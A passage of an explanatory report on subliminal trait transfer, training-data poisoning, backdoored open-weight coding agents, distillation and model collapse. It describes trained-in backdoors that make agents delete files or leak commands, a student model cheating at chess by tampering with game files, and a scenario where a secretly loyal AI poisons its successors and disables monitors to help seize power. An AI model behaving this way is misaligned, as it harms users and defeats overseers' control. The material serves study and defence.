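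The effect is not limited to low-rank adapters. Penalising large weight changes also strengthened transfer, as did adding new lists, but repeating old lists did not have the same effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that such constraints favour simple solutions, and that a general preference for cats may be a simpler way to fit the lists than learning the lists' many small irregularities. Training all the weights required orders of magnitude more lists than training a rank-2 adapter. Large developers have that much data, so the 3% figure is not very reassuring.

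Whether a student shows a trait it picked up can also depend on the system prompt. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named wolves in 50% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% for the untrained model. A product with its own system prompt might therefore never show the trait.

A trait may remain in a model even when its answers don't show it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built chains in which each new copy of a model was trained on number lists from the copy before it. The first teacher mentioned owls every time it was asked to choose an animal. The rate fell to 55.6% in the first student and 21.1% in the tenth, compared with none of 300 answers from the original model. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth students never mentioned owls, so a test under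 that condition alone would have missed the trait. But their activations were still shifted in the teacher's direction on every question. When the team added one of these shifts to the original model, it began to mention owls even without a system prompt.

The team chose two of the three teachers because most of their answers passed the filter, so these chains were not a random sample. In a fourth chain, few answers passed because the teacher mostly wrote words instead of numbers, and the trait died out.

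### Transfer between model families

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) passed preferences between unrelated models by replacing the number lists with ordinary questions and answers. The teacher, Google's Gemma 3 or GPT-4.1, had a system prompt telling it to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, and it answered everyday requests as briefly as possible. The team then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns related to the favoured subject, as well as any in which another model, informed of the attack, detected even the slightest favour towards that subject.

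The remaining answers look harmless, but students from other model families still acquired the preference. The team asked each student to name its favourite in 50 differently worded questions. After training on Gemma 3's pro-Reagan data, Qwen3-14B named Reagan 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B 74% of the time, but Gemma 4 did so only 6% of the time. Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.1 8B never named him after training on clean data.

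The team tried 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after the team applied some of them. The first column is a baseline where the team removed a random tenth of the data.

| Target | Random removal | Filtering by a model told about the attack | Paraphrasing every answer | Classifier trained on real poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
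| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

No defence stopped all four attacks, but some helped. Paraphrasing cut three of the four rates by half or more in this student, though it was less effective for the full GPT-4.1. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely, but the team had trained it on samples of the actual poison, which a real defender would not have.

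Phantom Transfer may not be subliminal in the same sense as the number lists. Feng and colleagues cite later work which found that models and people can often identify the preference by reading the data, and their own results agree. Some answers that passed the original filters were caught by the model-based filtering that the team later tested as a defence, and these suggest what the remaining traces might look like. One pro-British answer listed "bin liners" among things people forget to buy for a party, and another began a message of sympathy with "Oh, love". Any model trained on enough English text could associate such wording with Britain, which would explain why the preference transfers between model families and partly survives paraphrasing.

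The share of poisoned data also mattered more than the amount, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. The method is therefore a poor fit for someone who can only post a few pages on the web, but it suits a supplier who sells a whole dataset or a teacher model that generates most of one.

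Draganov and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made student models favour Catholicism when a question mentioned Reagan. Half of the training examples were poisoned, and filtering and paraphrasing again failed to remove the effect. Asking a model directly about its favourite things had exposed the simpler pro-Reagan attack every time, although it also flagged the clean model as suspicious 30% of the time. This test was much less effective on models with the backdoor.

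An attacker may not need to write any training data. Feng and colleagues also tested logit-linear selection, which starts with an existing collection of preferred and rejected answers. The attacker keeps the pairs in which a system prompt such as "You love owls" most increases a model's preference for the answer already marked as better. Training on these pairs can pass on the preference stated in the prompt, even though every pair comes from a genuine dataset.

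### Skills, backdoors and cheating

A one-line prompt can easily give a model a fondness for owls. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether students can also acquire things that are hard to produce with a prompt. The researchers taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a task that no model could have met in pretraining. The student trained on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests, with all digits removed. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula.

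The result depended on training the student on the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each position. A student trained only on the tokens the teacher chose learned to answer in the right format but could not predict the outputs. A developer can get token probabilities from its own models and from open-weight ones, but a competitor's chatbot may not provide them.

The tokens the teacher chose were enough to strengthen a skill that the student already had. The team trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In a test with slightly different settings, answers from a teacher without the counting training produced no improvement.

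Another teacher had a backdoor that made it reply in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student trained on 90,000 number lists, again with the teacher's probabilities. When prompts contained names from the teacher's training, the student replied in French to 23.5% of those with a woman's name and none of those with a man's. It also replied in French to 20.2% of prompts with women's names that the teacher had never trained on, so it had partly learned the general rule.

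The last test concerned reward hacking. The team used a steering vector to make a teacher cheat at chess by tampering with the game's files, then trained students on the teacher's number lists and probabilities. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers without the vector.

The steering-vector explanation is also incomplete, because a single vector applied at one layer of the model does not capture everything the student learned. Dubiński and colleagues searched directly for a vector that would give an untrained model the same skills. On the random network, the best vector matched the student on ordinary inputs but did much worse on inputs outside the training range. For letter counting, the best vector reached only 48.8%.

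### Traits in a judge's scores

In reinforcement learning, a judge model often scores the student's answers, and the student never sees any text from the judge. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a trait can pass through the scores alone. Small students, with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. Each judge was a copy of its student, but with a preference for one animal. Training favoured whichever of eight attempts the judge scored highest, and they compared each student with a matching student whose judge preferred a different animal.

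Of 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, 17 showed statistically reliable transfer. The effects were small, typically changing the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several cases the animals the student named did not measurably change. Removing only the difference between the two judges' scores eliminated the transfer. Judges from another model family produced no detectable transfer.

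The judges were also unusual in that they scored each list by how probable they found it, rather than grading the quality of an answer. This let their preferences affect the scores in odd ways. For example, judges of invented words favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. A judge with a checklist might pass on less of its preferences. However, Kim and Choi report that judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers changed some students' actual answers in the same direction, which is a more practical concern.

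### Ordinary poison rarely spreads

Poison can also pass visibly from teacher to student, if the teacher writes the attacker's text into its answers. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested how often this happens. They poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then had the model answer ordinary questions. The poison usually worked on the model itself but appeared in well under 1% of its answers in nearly every test, and never in more than 1.1%.

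The likely reason is that few questions trigger the poisoned behavior. A model trained to praise a politician does so when someone asks about that politician, and at most 0.24% of the questions in several large public collections were about any of the poisoned subjects. Poisoning the first model more heavily would not help the attacker much, because the attacker does not choose the questions.

But when the attacker's text was placed inside otherwise normal training answers, the model learned to insert it into answers on unrelated subjects. In most of the backdoor tests, the text then appeared in more than half of the synthetic data. The attack often worked less well on the first model, unless the attacker also included some ordinary poison. Someone who reads a sample of the answers should easily notice text that appears in half of them. An automatic check for sudden jumps in perplexity caught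 87% of crudely inserted text but only 29% of text that was blended in, and it wrongly flagged 14% of clean examples.

Liang and colleagues counted only visible text, but synthetic data with no visible poison can still pass on a backdoor when the teacher and student share a starting point. In *Beyond Owls*, a student model picked up a French backdoor from lists that contained neither names nor French.

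### How close these settings are to real training

The number-list experiments most resemble a developer fine-tuning a model on text from a modified copy of the same model. A new model pretrained from random weights does not share its teacher's starting point, even if the same company made both. Many of the worked answers in Olmo 3's post-training came from Qwen and DeepSeek models. Olmo 3 probably would not have picked up a trait hidden in arbitrary patterns in those answers, but it could have picked up a preference that shows in their choice of words.

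Most of the experiments also use conditions that make transfer more likely. Usually a single teacher writes all the data, with instructions to think constantly about its favourite animal. Vo and colleagues note that transfer is weaker when the teacher gets its trait from fine-tuning, as a real model with a hidden problem probably would. Real datasets mix text from several teachers with human text, which should dilute any signal that depends on its share of the data. But commercial datasets are far larger than those in most of these experiments, and Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthens transfer. The experiments on mathematical reasoning, code and ordinary requests are better evidence of a practical risk than those on number lists, because they use the kinds of data that developers train on.

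### Defences

Liu and colleagues' defence limits how far the student drifts during training. They first measure how the unwanted system prompt changes the probabilities of a fixed set of test answers. They then track how far the student moves in that direction as it trains, and penalise it for leaving a narrow range. In their test with a misaligned teacher, this cut the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task. However, the defence requires the developer to know which trait to look for.

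*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by comparing datasets from different suppliers. The method trains one model on each dataset and combines the models' predictions, keeping a change from the original model only if every new model makes it. For example, if the original model gives "panda" a probability of 10% and the two new models give it 60% and 12%, the combined prediction is about 12%, because both new models raise the probability at least that far. The combined models then write new answers, and a fresh student trains on them.

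In one test, both datasets taught the model to end its answers with a joke, while hidden signals in number lists taught one model to like pandas and the other eagles. The final student ended 86.17% of its answers with a joke, but its preference for the two animals was only 0.55 percentage points above the original model's. The method also worked when three of four datasets taught dangerous medical advice, because it required all four to agree. When only three had to agree, 36 of 80 medical answers were bad.

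The defence assumes that more suppliers teach the wanted skill than any one unwanted behaviour. An attacker who poses as several suppliers could defeat it, and Narang and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to it. The defence would also fail if all the suppliers had used the same teacher model, since every dataset could then carry the same trait.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) designed a method for that situation in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*. They have one teacher generate several datasets on different tasks, train a copy of the original model on each, and record how the weights change. A trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, whereas the skills needed for each task vary. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.1 and 1.0 in the direction of a trait, and by 4, 4 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The averages are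 1 and 6, so the average change is mostly skill. The variances are about 0.0067 and 8. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill, which makes the trait stand out.

A developer can exaggerate the resulting direction to see what it does, then remove it. In Egan and colleagues' tests, which covered only animal preferences, exaggerating the direction made the model mention the hidden animal in answers about other things. Removing it suppressed the preference and barely reduced performance on other tasks. The method always returns some direction, so a person has to decide whether it represents a trait or a skill that all the tasks share.

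Other methods try to identify the trait from the data or the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies it from changes in the student's adapter, without access to the training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) searches for the system prompt that makes a suspicious dataset most probable. In theory, no prompt fits the data better than the one the teacher had. The search produced readable prompts, and 18 of 20 named the hidden animal. It sometimes succeeded even when a student trained on the data did not acquire the trait, so it could serve as a warning before training. It also recovered descriptions of traits such as sycophancy from preference data chosen by logit-linear selection, even when the search used a different model from the one that selected the data.

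This search can find only traits that a prompt can describe. Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that matched their student models at counting letters or predicting the random network, so the search might miss a skill or backdoor of that kind.

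## What are the risks of building on another organisation's model?

Most organisations build on somebody else's large model instead of pretraining their own. Some download an open-weight model and continue training it. This brings anything hidden in its weights into their own product, but they can test the model for as long as they like, and nobody can change it remotely. Others pay for answers from a model they cannot download, or gather them from the web, and train their own model to imitate those answers. They depend on the original model's owner, who can alter what it writes at any time.

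### Malicious files and malicious weights

A downloaded model can do harm as soon as a user opens the file. Developers long shared weights as pickle files, a general-purpose format from the programming language Python. A pickle file can contain instructions that the computer carries out while opening it, so an attacker can use one to install ordinary malware. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), a study of an agent that secretly leaks data, notes that security researchers have found such malicious files on public model-sharing sites. Scanners look for dangerous instructions in pickle files, and a newer format, safetensors, excludes instructions by storing only the weights and a description of their arrangement. Some models also come with their own program code, which users have to check separately.

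Neither measure helps against a backdoor in the weights. The file contains nothing to execute, so it passes the scan. The harm comes later, when a person or program acts on what the model writes. In a coding agent, a program called the harness gives the model the user's request and the contents of files, then automatically runs the commands the model writes, often with all the user's permissions.

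### Backdoored coding agents

In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warned in *Trained to betray* that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with that paper, measured the danger from checkpoints. In this study, the attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model to contain a backdoor, publishes the model and has no further contact with it. The backdoor activates when the agent reads something containing the trigger, such as a file in the user's project. Depending on the version of the backdoor, the agent then deletes the user's files, sends the attacker a record of the user's commands, or opens the computer to remote control.

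The researchers planted these backdoors in two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, and tested them on five open-source projects that were not in the training data. With one poisoned example for every two clean ones, the attacks succeeded in between 84% and 95% of attempts. With one for every four, they succeeded in between 33% and 63%. The researchers tried lower ratios with only one attack, which never worked on these projects at one to ten or below. An outsider could hardly reach the ratios that worked by posting on the web, but someone who controls the training can choose any ratio. Without the trigger, the agents issued the attacker's command in only one of the 12 combinations of model, attack and ratio, where they did so in 5% of tests.

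Planting the backdoor made the models worse at programming. The researchers then repaired them with a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks and the success rate of the attack that leaks commands.

| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
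| 4 billion, backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| 4 billion, after repair | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion, original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| 9 billion, backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| 9 billion, after repair | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The smaller model outperformed the original on one benchmark, which would give users a reason to prefer the poisoned version. The larger one hardly recovered, mainly because it ran out of time on more tasks. The backdoor survived the repair training in both models, but the attacker chose that training and kept it short. A company that trained the model for much longer on its own data might weaken the backdoor more, although the agents in *Malice in Agentland* kept their backdoors after training on thousands of clean examples.

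The backdoor also worked in harnesses that the attacker had not used in training, though less reliably. The training examples came from Claude Code, where the average success rate was above 90%. The rate was about 75% in a harness called Pi, and 37% and 63% for the two models in OpenAI's Codex.

Defenders may be able to catch this attack by reading the agent's reasoning, because the poisoned examples taught the models to comment on the trigger before acting on it. When Syros and colleagues removed those comments from the training data, the attack's success rate on the unfamiliar projects fell to 1% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. However, the larger model still issued the command 61% of the time on tasks like those it had trained on, so bigger models may be able to learn such a backdoor without mentioning the trigger in their reasoning.

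An attacker who can edit a model's weights does not need to train it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes Lazarus, the attack from *Lazare, veni foras*, which edits fewer than ten neurons. In one example, a change of date made an agent download and run the attacker's code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen criminals use the technique. A model trained in-house is also exposed, since an intruder could edit it in storage.

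The most reliable check is to compare the weights with the original. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes in a few places. This check requires a trustworthy original, and it would probably miss a backdoor planted by fine-tuning, as in *Kerkoporta*. Microsoft's other recommendations, which don't depend on finding the backdoor, include giving agents only the permissions they need, running their code in isolation, restricting their network access, and having a person approve risky commands.

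### Backdoors for under $100

In July 2026, security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear backdoored an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100, as Priyadarshini (2026) reported in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*. Paxton-Fear had described the experiment on X. According to a July article by Antipov, she first taught the model a new coding style, which it kept even when told to switch back. She then used ten training examples to make it write code with a flaw that could let an attacker run commands. The flaw also appeared in programs on subjects outside the examples, and larger models were easier to change than smaller ones.

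Antipov gives no success rate and mentions no trigger. If the model writes the flaw into programs of every kind, a developer who reviews its code has a good chance of noticing. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a more selective attack, in which models put malicious code into all their changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, but behaved normally on every other task tested. Training each model took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor. Antipov also describes a model, built by David Kaplan of the company Origin, that quietly emailed data to an outsider when it worked on drug development.

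AI agents can now plant backdoors in models themselves. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Plant Hidden Backdoors in Vision Models by Editing Weights Directly*, reports on a study in which two Claude models edited the weights of five open-weight models that read images and text. Each backdoor cost under $30 to plant. The edits changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, and the backdoors worked up to 100% of the time.

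These prices cover making a backdoored model but not getting people to use it. That may not be very hard either, since Harabor and colleagues note that some "abliterated" models have been downloaded millions of times. Semgrep, the security company where Paxton-Fear also works, wrote in *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain Problem* (2026) that there was no public evidence of deliberate poisoning in widely used open models. This is only mildly reassuring, because a well-made backdoor would leave little evidence.

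### What tests of Chinese models found

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), runs the main official tests of these models. CAISI checks for censorship, political slant and weak security, which testers can see without knowing a backdoor's trigger.

In 2025, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models and four American ones on 190 politically sensitive questions about Chinese history and politics. DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate or misleading answers as the American ones, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). iHLS, a security news site, reports that the slant was similar in English and Chinese. NIST found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, by contrast, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively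 little in English, Spanish or Arabic. A company that tested Kimi only in English could therefore ship a product that gives Chinese-speaking users censored answers.

The same evaluation found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. Unlike with a backdoor, any attacker can exploit this weakness, not just the model's maker. NIST found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI released in June 2026, was potentially more robust against such hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested. However, GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison.

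In the best-known finding about insecure code, the security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of ordinary tests, but in 27% when the prompt said that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase may be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line. It also resembles a backdoor with a political trigger, and the code is equally unsafe for a user in Tibet whether or not the flaws were intended.

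Further training can remove at least some of the censorship. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". In 2025, the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove censorship.

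Removing a model's censorship by retraining is weak evidence that retraining can also remove backdoors. A developer who knows that a model avoids a subject can train it on good answers about that subject, but nobody can write such examples for an unknown trigger. A model that discusses Uyghurs freely may still write unsafe code for them, so a developer has to test for each problem separately after retraining.

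### The argument over open weights

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. According to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, they found that start-ups and large companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs call this a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

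A ban on Chinese models would protect the government from a Chinese developer that hides something in its model's weights, a danger that testing cannot rule out. It would be less effective against the attacks that researchers have demonstrated, in which a third party alters a model after its release, because an attacker could alter an American open model in the same way.

Open-weight models also have security advantages over closed ones. A company can run an open-weight model on its own computers, so the model's developer never sees its data, and the model does not change unless the company changes it. The company can also retrain the model, as Perplexity did, and outside researchers can study the weights. However, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a hosted service's refusal rules and usage logs do not carry over to a local copy,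 which helps attackers as well as companies with confidential information.

Sources disagree about how useful it is to inspect a model. Semgrep argues that engineers can take apart an ordinary program and work out everything it does, but have almost no ability to do this with a model. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that this is the wrong test, and that users need to know where a model came from, whether others can reproduce its training, and whether anyone has tampered with it. The two largely agree on the remedy, since Semgrep also wants records of origin and independent auditors. Published weights allow some of these checks, such as comparing a copy with the original, which the customer of a closed model cannot do. But only published training data, as with Olmo 3, would let an outsider look for the source of a backdoor that was there from the start.

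### Training on a rival's answers

Distilling open-weight models, as Olmo 3's developers did, is common and often uncontroversial. The disputes are about closed models, whose terms of use generally forbid customers from using the models' answers to train competing ones.

In February 2026, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was continuing to distil American models. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

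For comparison, one stage of Olmo 3's post-training used about 2.3 million prompts with worked answers, so MiniMax and Moonshot AI could have built a large training set from what Anthropic says they took. DeepSeek's total is much smaller, but a small number of exchanges can still be useful to a developer. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions.

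DeepSeek had answered similar accusations in 2025, in its *Nature* article on R1. It denied deliberately distilling OpenAI's models, but said the web pages used to pretrain R1's base model contained many answers generated by those models. This is plausible, since chatbot answers are common online, and it means a developer can train on a rival's outputs without opening an account. Such pages would not explain millions of exchanges through fraudulent accounts, however. Other critics, including Elon Musk, accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors.

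American developers have responded by making answers harder to collect. Anthropic described classifiers to detect signs of distillation in customers' requests, stricter checks on new accounts, and sharing information with other companies. OpenAI shows users a summary of its models' reasoning instead of the full text, which a student model learns most from. Anthropic also said it was developing ways to make answers less useful for distillation.

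### Answers that spoil or mark the student

The owner of a teacher model can alter its answers so that they still help a human reader but a student model trained on them learns badly. Savani, Trockman and colleagues showed one way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). A model often has several good choices for the next token. For each, the method estimates the harm, d, that training on that token would do to a typical student, and multiplies the token's usual probability by e^(λd), where λ sets the strength. Suppose "so" and "hence" are equally good, with d = 0 for "so" and d = 1 for "hence". If λ is 1, the probability of "hence" rises from 50% to 73% after rescaling. No single choice looks odd, but over many thousands of tokens the harm adds up. In their tests on mathematics, students learned much less from the altered reasoning, while the teacher's accuracy fell only slightly.

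Text with altered reasoning is hard to filter out. Developers usually check distilled mathematics by its final answer, which can still be correct when the reasoning has been altered.

Owners can also watermark their model's outputs so that they can later recognise a student trained on them. The watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, with a division that depends on the preceding words, and makes the teacher slightly more likely to choose green tokens. The student picks up some of this bias. To test a suspect model, the owner has it generate, for example, 10,000 tokens and counts the green ones. A model that was never trained on watermarked text should produce about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,200 would be four standard deviations too high, which would happen by chance about once in 30,000 tests. In *Watermarking Makes Language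 Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected such training with high confidence even when only 5% of the student's fine-tuning text was watermarked.

A positive result shows that the student trained on the teacher's text, but not how its developer got that text. If DeepSeek's account of its web data is right, an innocent developer's model could test positive. A developer who deliberately used the teacher's answers might avoid detection by paraphrasing them first, which weakens the watermark.

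Distillation carries risks for the student's developer, although it is usually discussed as a threat to the teacher's owner. The owner can send altered answers to suspicious accounts and normal ones to paying customers. Spoiling the reasoning in the altered answers is a fairly mild use of this power. The owner could also use them to pass on a preference to the student, as in the Phantom Transfer experiments. A developer that broke the terms of use to get the answers is in a poor position to complain about them.

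Buying the answers through a middleman adds another party to trust. Anthropic says the Chinese developers reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A reseller could substitute answers from a cheaper model or add poisoned answers of its own, and the buyer has no originals to compare them with. A developer that distils an open-weight model can avoid both problems by running the teacher itself, though it still has to trust the teacher's weights.

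## Can developers use their own models to train the next ones?

A developer that uses its own models as teachers and graders does not have to rely on answers from a competitor's model or weights from a source it does not know. It knows how it trained its own models and can inspect them. But the next model may inherit faults that the developer has not found in an older one.

### The jobs models now do

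An early example was constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2022. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, called the constitution. A model answered provocative requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them. The team trained the model on the rewritten answers, then had it compare pairs of answers and pick the one that better fitted a principle. They used these choices instead of human judgements of harmfulness to train the reward model, though people still judged helpfulness.

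Developers have since used models for many more tasks. In Olmo 3's training, models rewrote web text, answered prompts, built tests for programming answers and graded conversations. Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter Llama 3's training data (Young, *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, 2026). Axios reported in August 2026 that Anthropic heavily uses Mythos 5 and an unreleased model, Model 2, for coding, agentic work and generating data (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*).

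Models also write the software that runs the pipeline. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Anthropic's securities filing in October put the share at about 90%, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). Another copy of Claude reviews each change before it enters the codebase. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chat website.

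Claude's share of the research is smaller but growing fast. Anthropic estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of its AI research and development in August (also reported in Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). In a standard test of speeding up code that trains a small model, Claude's average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times.

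Claude is weaker at deciding what to try next. Anthropic had a judge model compare Claude's suggestions with researchers' own choices. The judge preferred Claude's suggestion 64% of the time at 129 moments when the researcher had chosen poorly, but only about 20% of the time at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much this work speeds up Anthropic's progress. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent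 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

### Errors that grow

Training a model on its own judgements can strengthen its mistakes. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) had a model answer each question many times, then trained it on the most common answer. This still raised overall accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 74.4% to 82.1%.

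Training on majority votes can raise a model's average accuracy while making it worse on questions it usually gets wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model picks the right one 60% of the time, and the developer takes a majority vote of 11 attempts. The vote is right 75% of the time. If the next model matches that rate, a majority vote of 11 of its attempts is right 97% of the time. But if the first model is right only 40% of the time, the same two rounds raise the error rate from 60% to 97%. The method makes the model more consistent, but it can't distinguish a correct belief from a common mistake.

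Checks from outside the model can break this loop. Developers can run code against tests and check some mathematics problems against known answers. Open-ended work has no such check, so developers use another model to judge it, but a model from the same family may make the same mistake. Some of Anthropic's measures of Claude's progress have this weakness, since a Claude model judges whether a coding session succeeded.

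### Variety that disappears

Models can also lose rare knowledge if each one trains on text written by the previous one. Suppose 1 in 100 documents contains a certain dialect word. A model learns this rate exactly and writes 100 new documents, and the next model trains only on those. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.99^100, or about 37%, and in that case no later model can learn it. If the word survives, its rate may have changed, perhaps to 2%, and the next model learns the new rate. After enough rounds, the word will have disappeared in 99% of runs and spread to every document in the remaining 1%.

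A bigger corpus protects this word but not rarer ones. In a corpus of a million documents, a word that appears in only one has the same 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this effect model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They trained a series of small language models, all versions of OPT-125m, each on the output of the one before. Scientific American's *AI-Generated Data Can Poison Future AI Models*, which covered an early version of the work, reported that by the tenth model, a prompt about historical English architecture produced gibberish about jackrabbits. Another team's image generator went from recognisable flowers and birds to blurs by its third generation.

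These experiments mostly discarded the original data, which a developer has no reason to do. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of it in each round, the model got only slightly worse. Suppose the developer in the example keeps the first 100 documents and adds each new batch of 100 to the pile. The first generated batch makes up half the pile, the next a third, then a quarter. A batch that is a third of the pile shifts the word's rate by only a third of the batch's random error, which adds a ninth of that error's variance. Over any number of rounds, the added variance is at most 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which is less than two thirds of the variance from a single batch. If each batch replaced the last instead, each early round would add almost the full variance. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar limit for a simple statistical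 model, and found that small language models also avoided collapse when the data accumulated.

So model collapse looks largely preventable, as long as the developer can tell which data is original, but that is getting harder. Researchers at the Swiss institute EPFL asked crowd workers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that about a third of the 46 summaries had involved ChatGPT. Shumailov told Scientific American that data goes out of date, so a developer cannot rely only on an archive from before chatbots.

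### Secret loyalties across generations

Keeping the original data would not stop a model that was trying to shape its successor. *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note from the research organisation Forethought, examines this danger. In its scenario, an attacker (possibly a foreign state, an employee or a misaligned AI system) poisons one model's training to make it secretly loyal to a particular person. The developer later hands almost all of its research to the model, which tampers with the training of its successors to give them the same loyalty. Eventually all of the company's most capable models share it, and they help that person seize power.

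The loyalty might always be active, or it might need a password to trigger it. In the second case, an insider puts the password into the company's code or the model's standing instructions, and each copy of the model that reads it passes it on to other copies. Forethought also describes a simpler backdoor, whose password just removes the model's safety restrictions. An insider could use the unrestricted model to plant a loyalty in a later one. The same password might also disable the models meant to report such an attack. Forethought considers this backdoor much less worrying than a secret loyalty, but possibly much harder to defend against.

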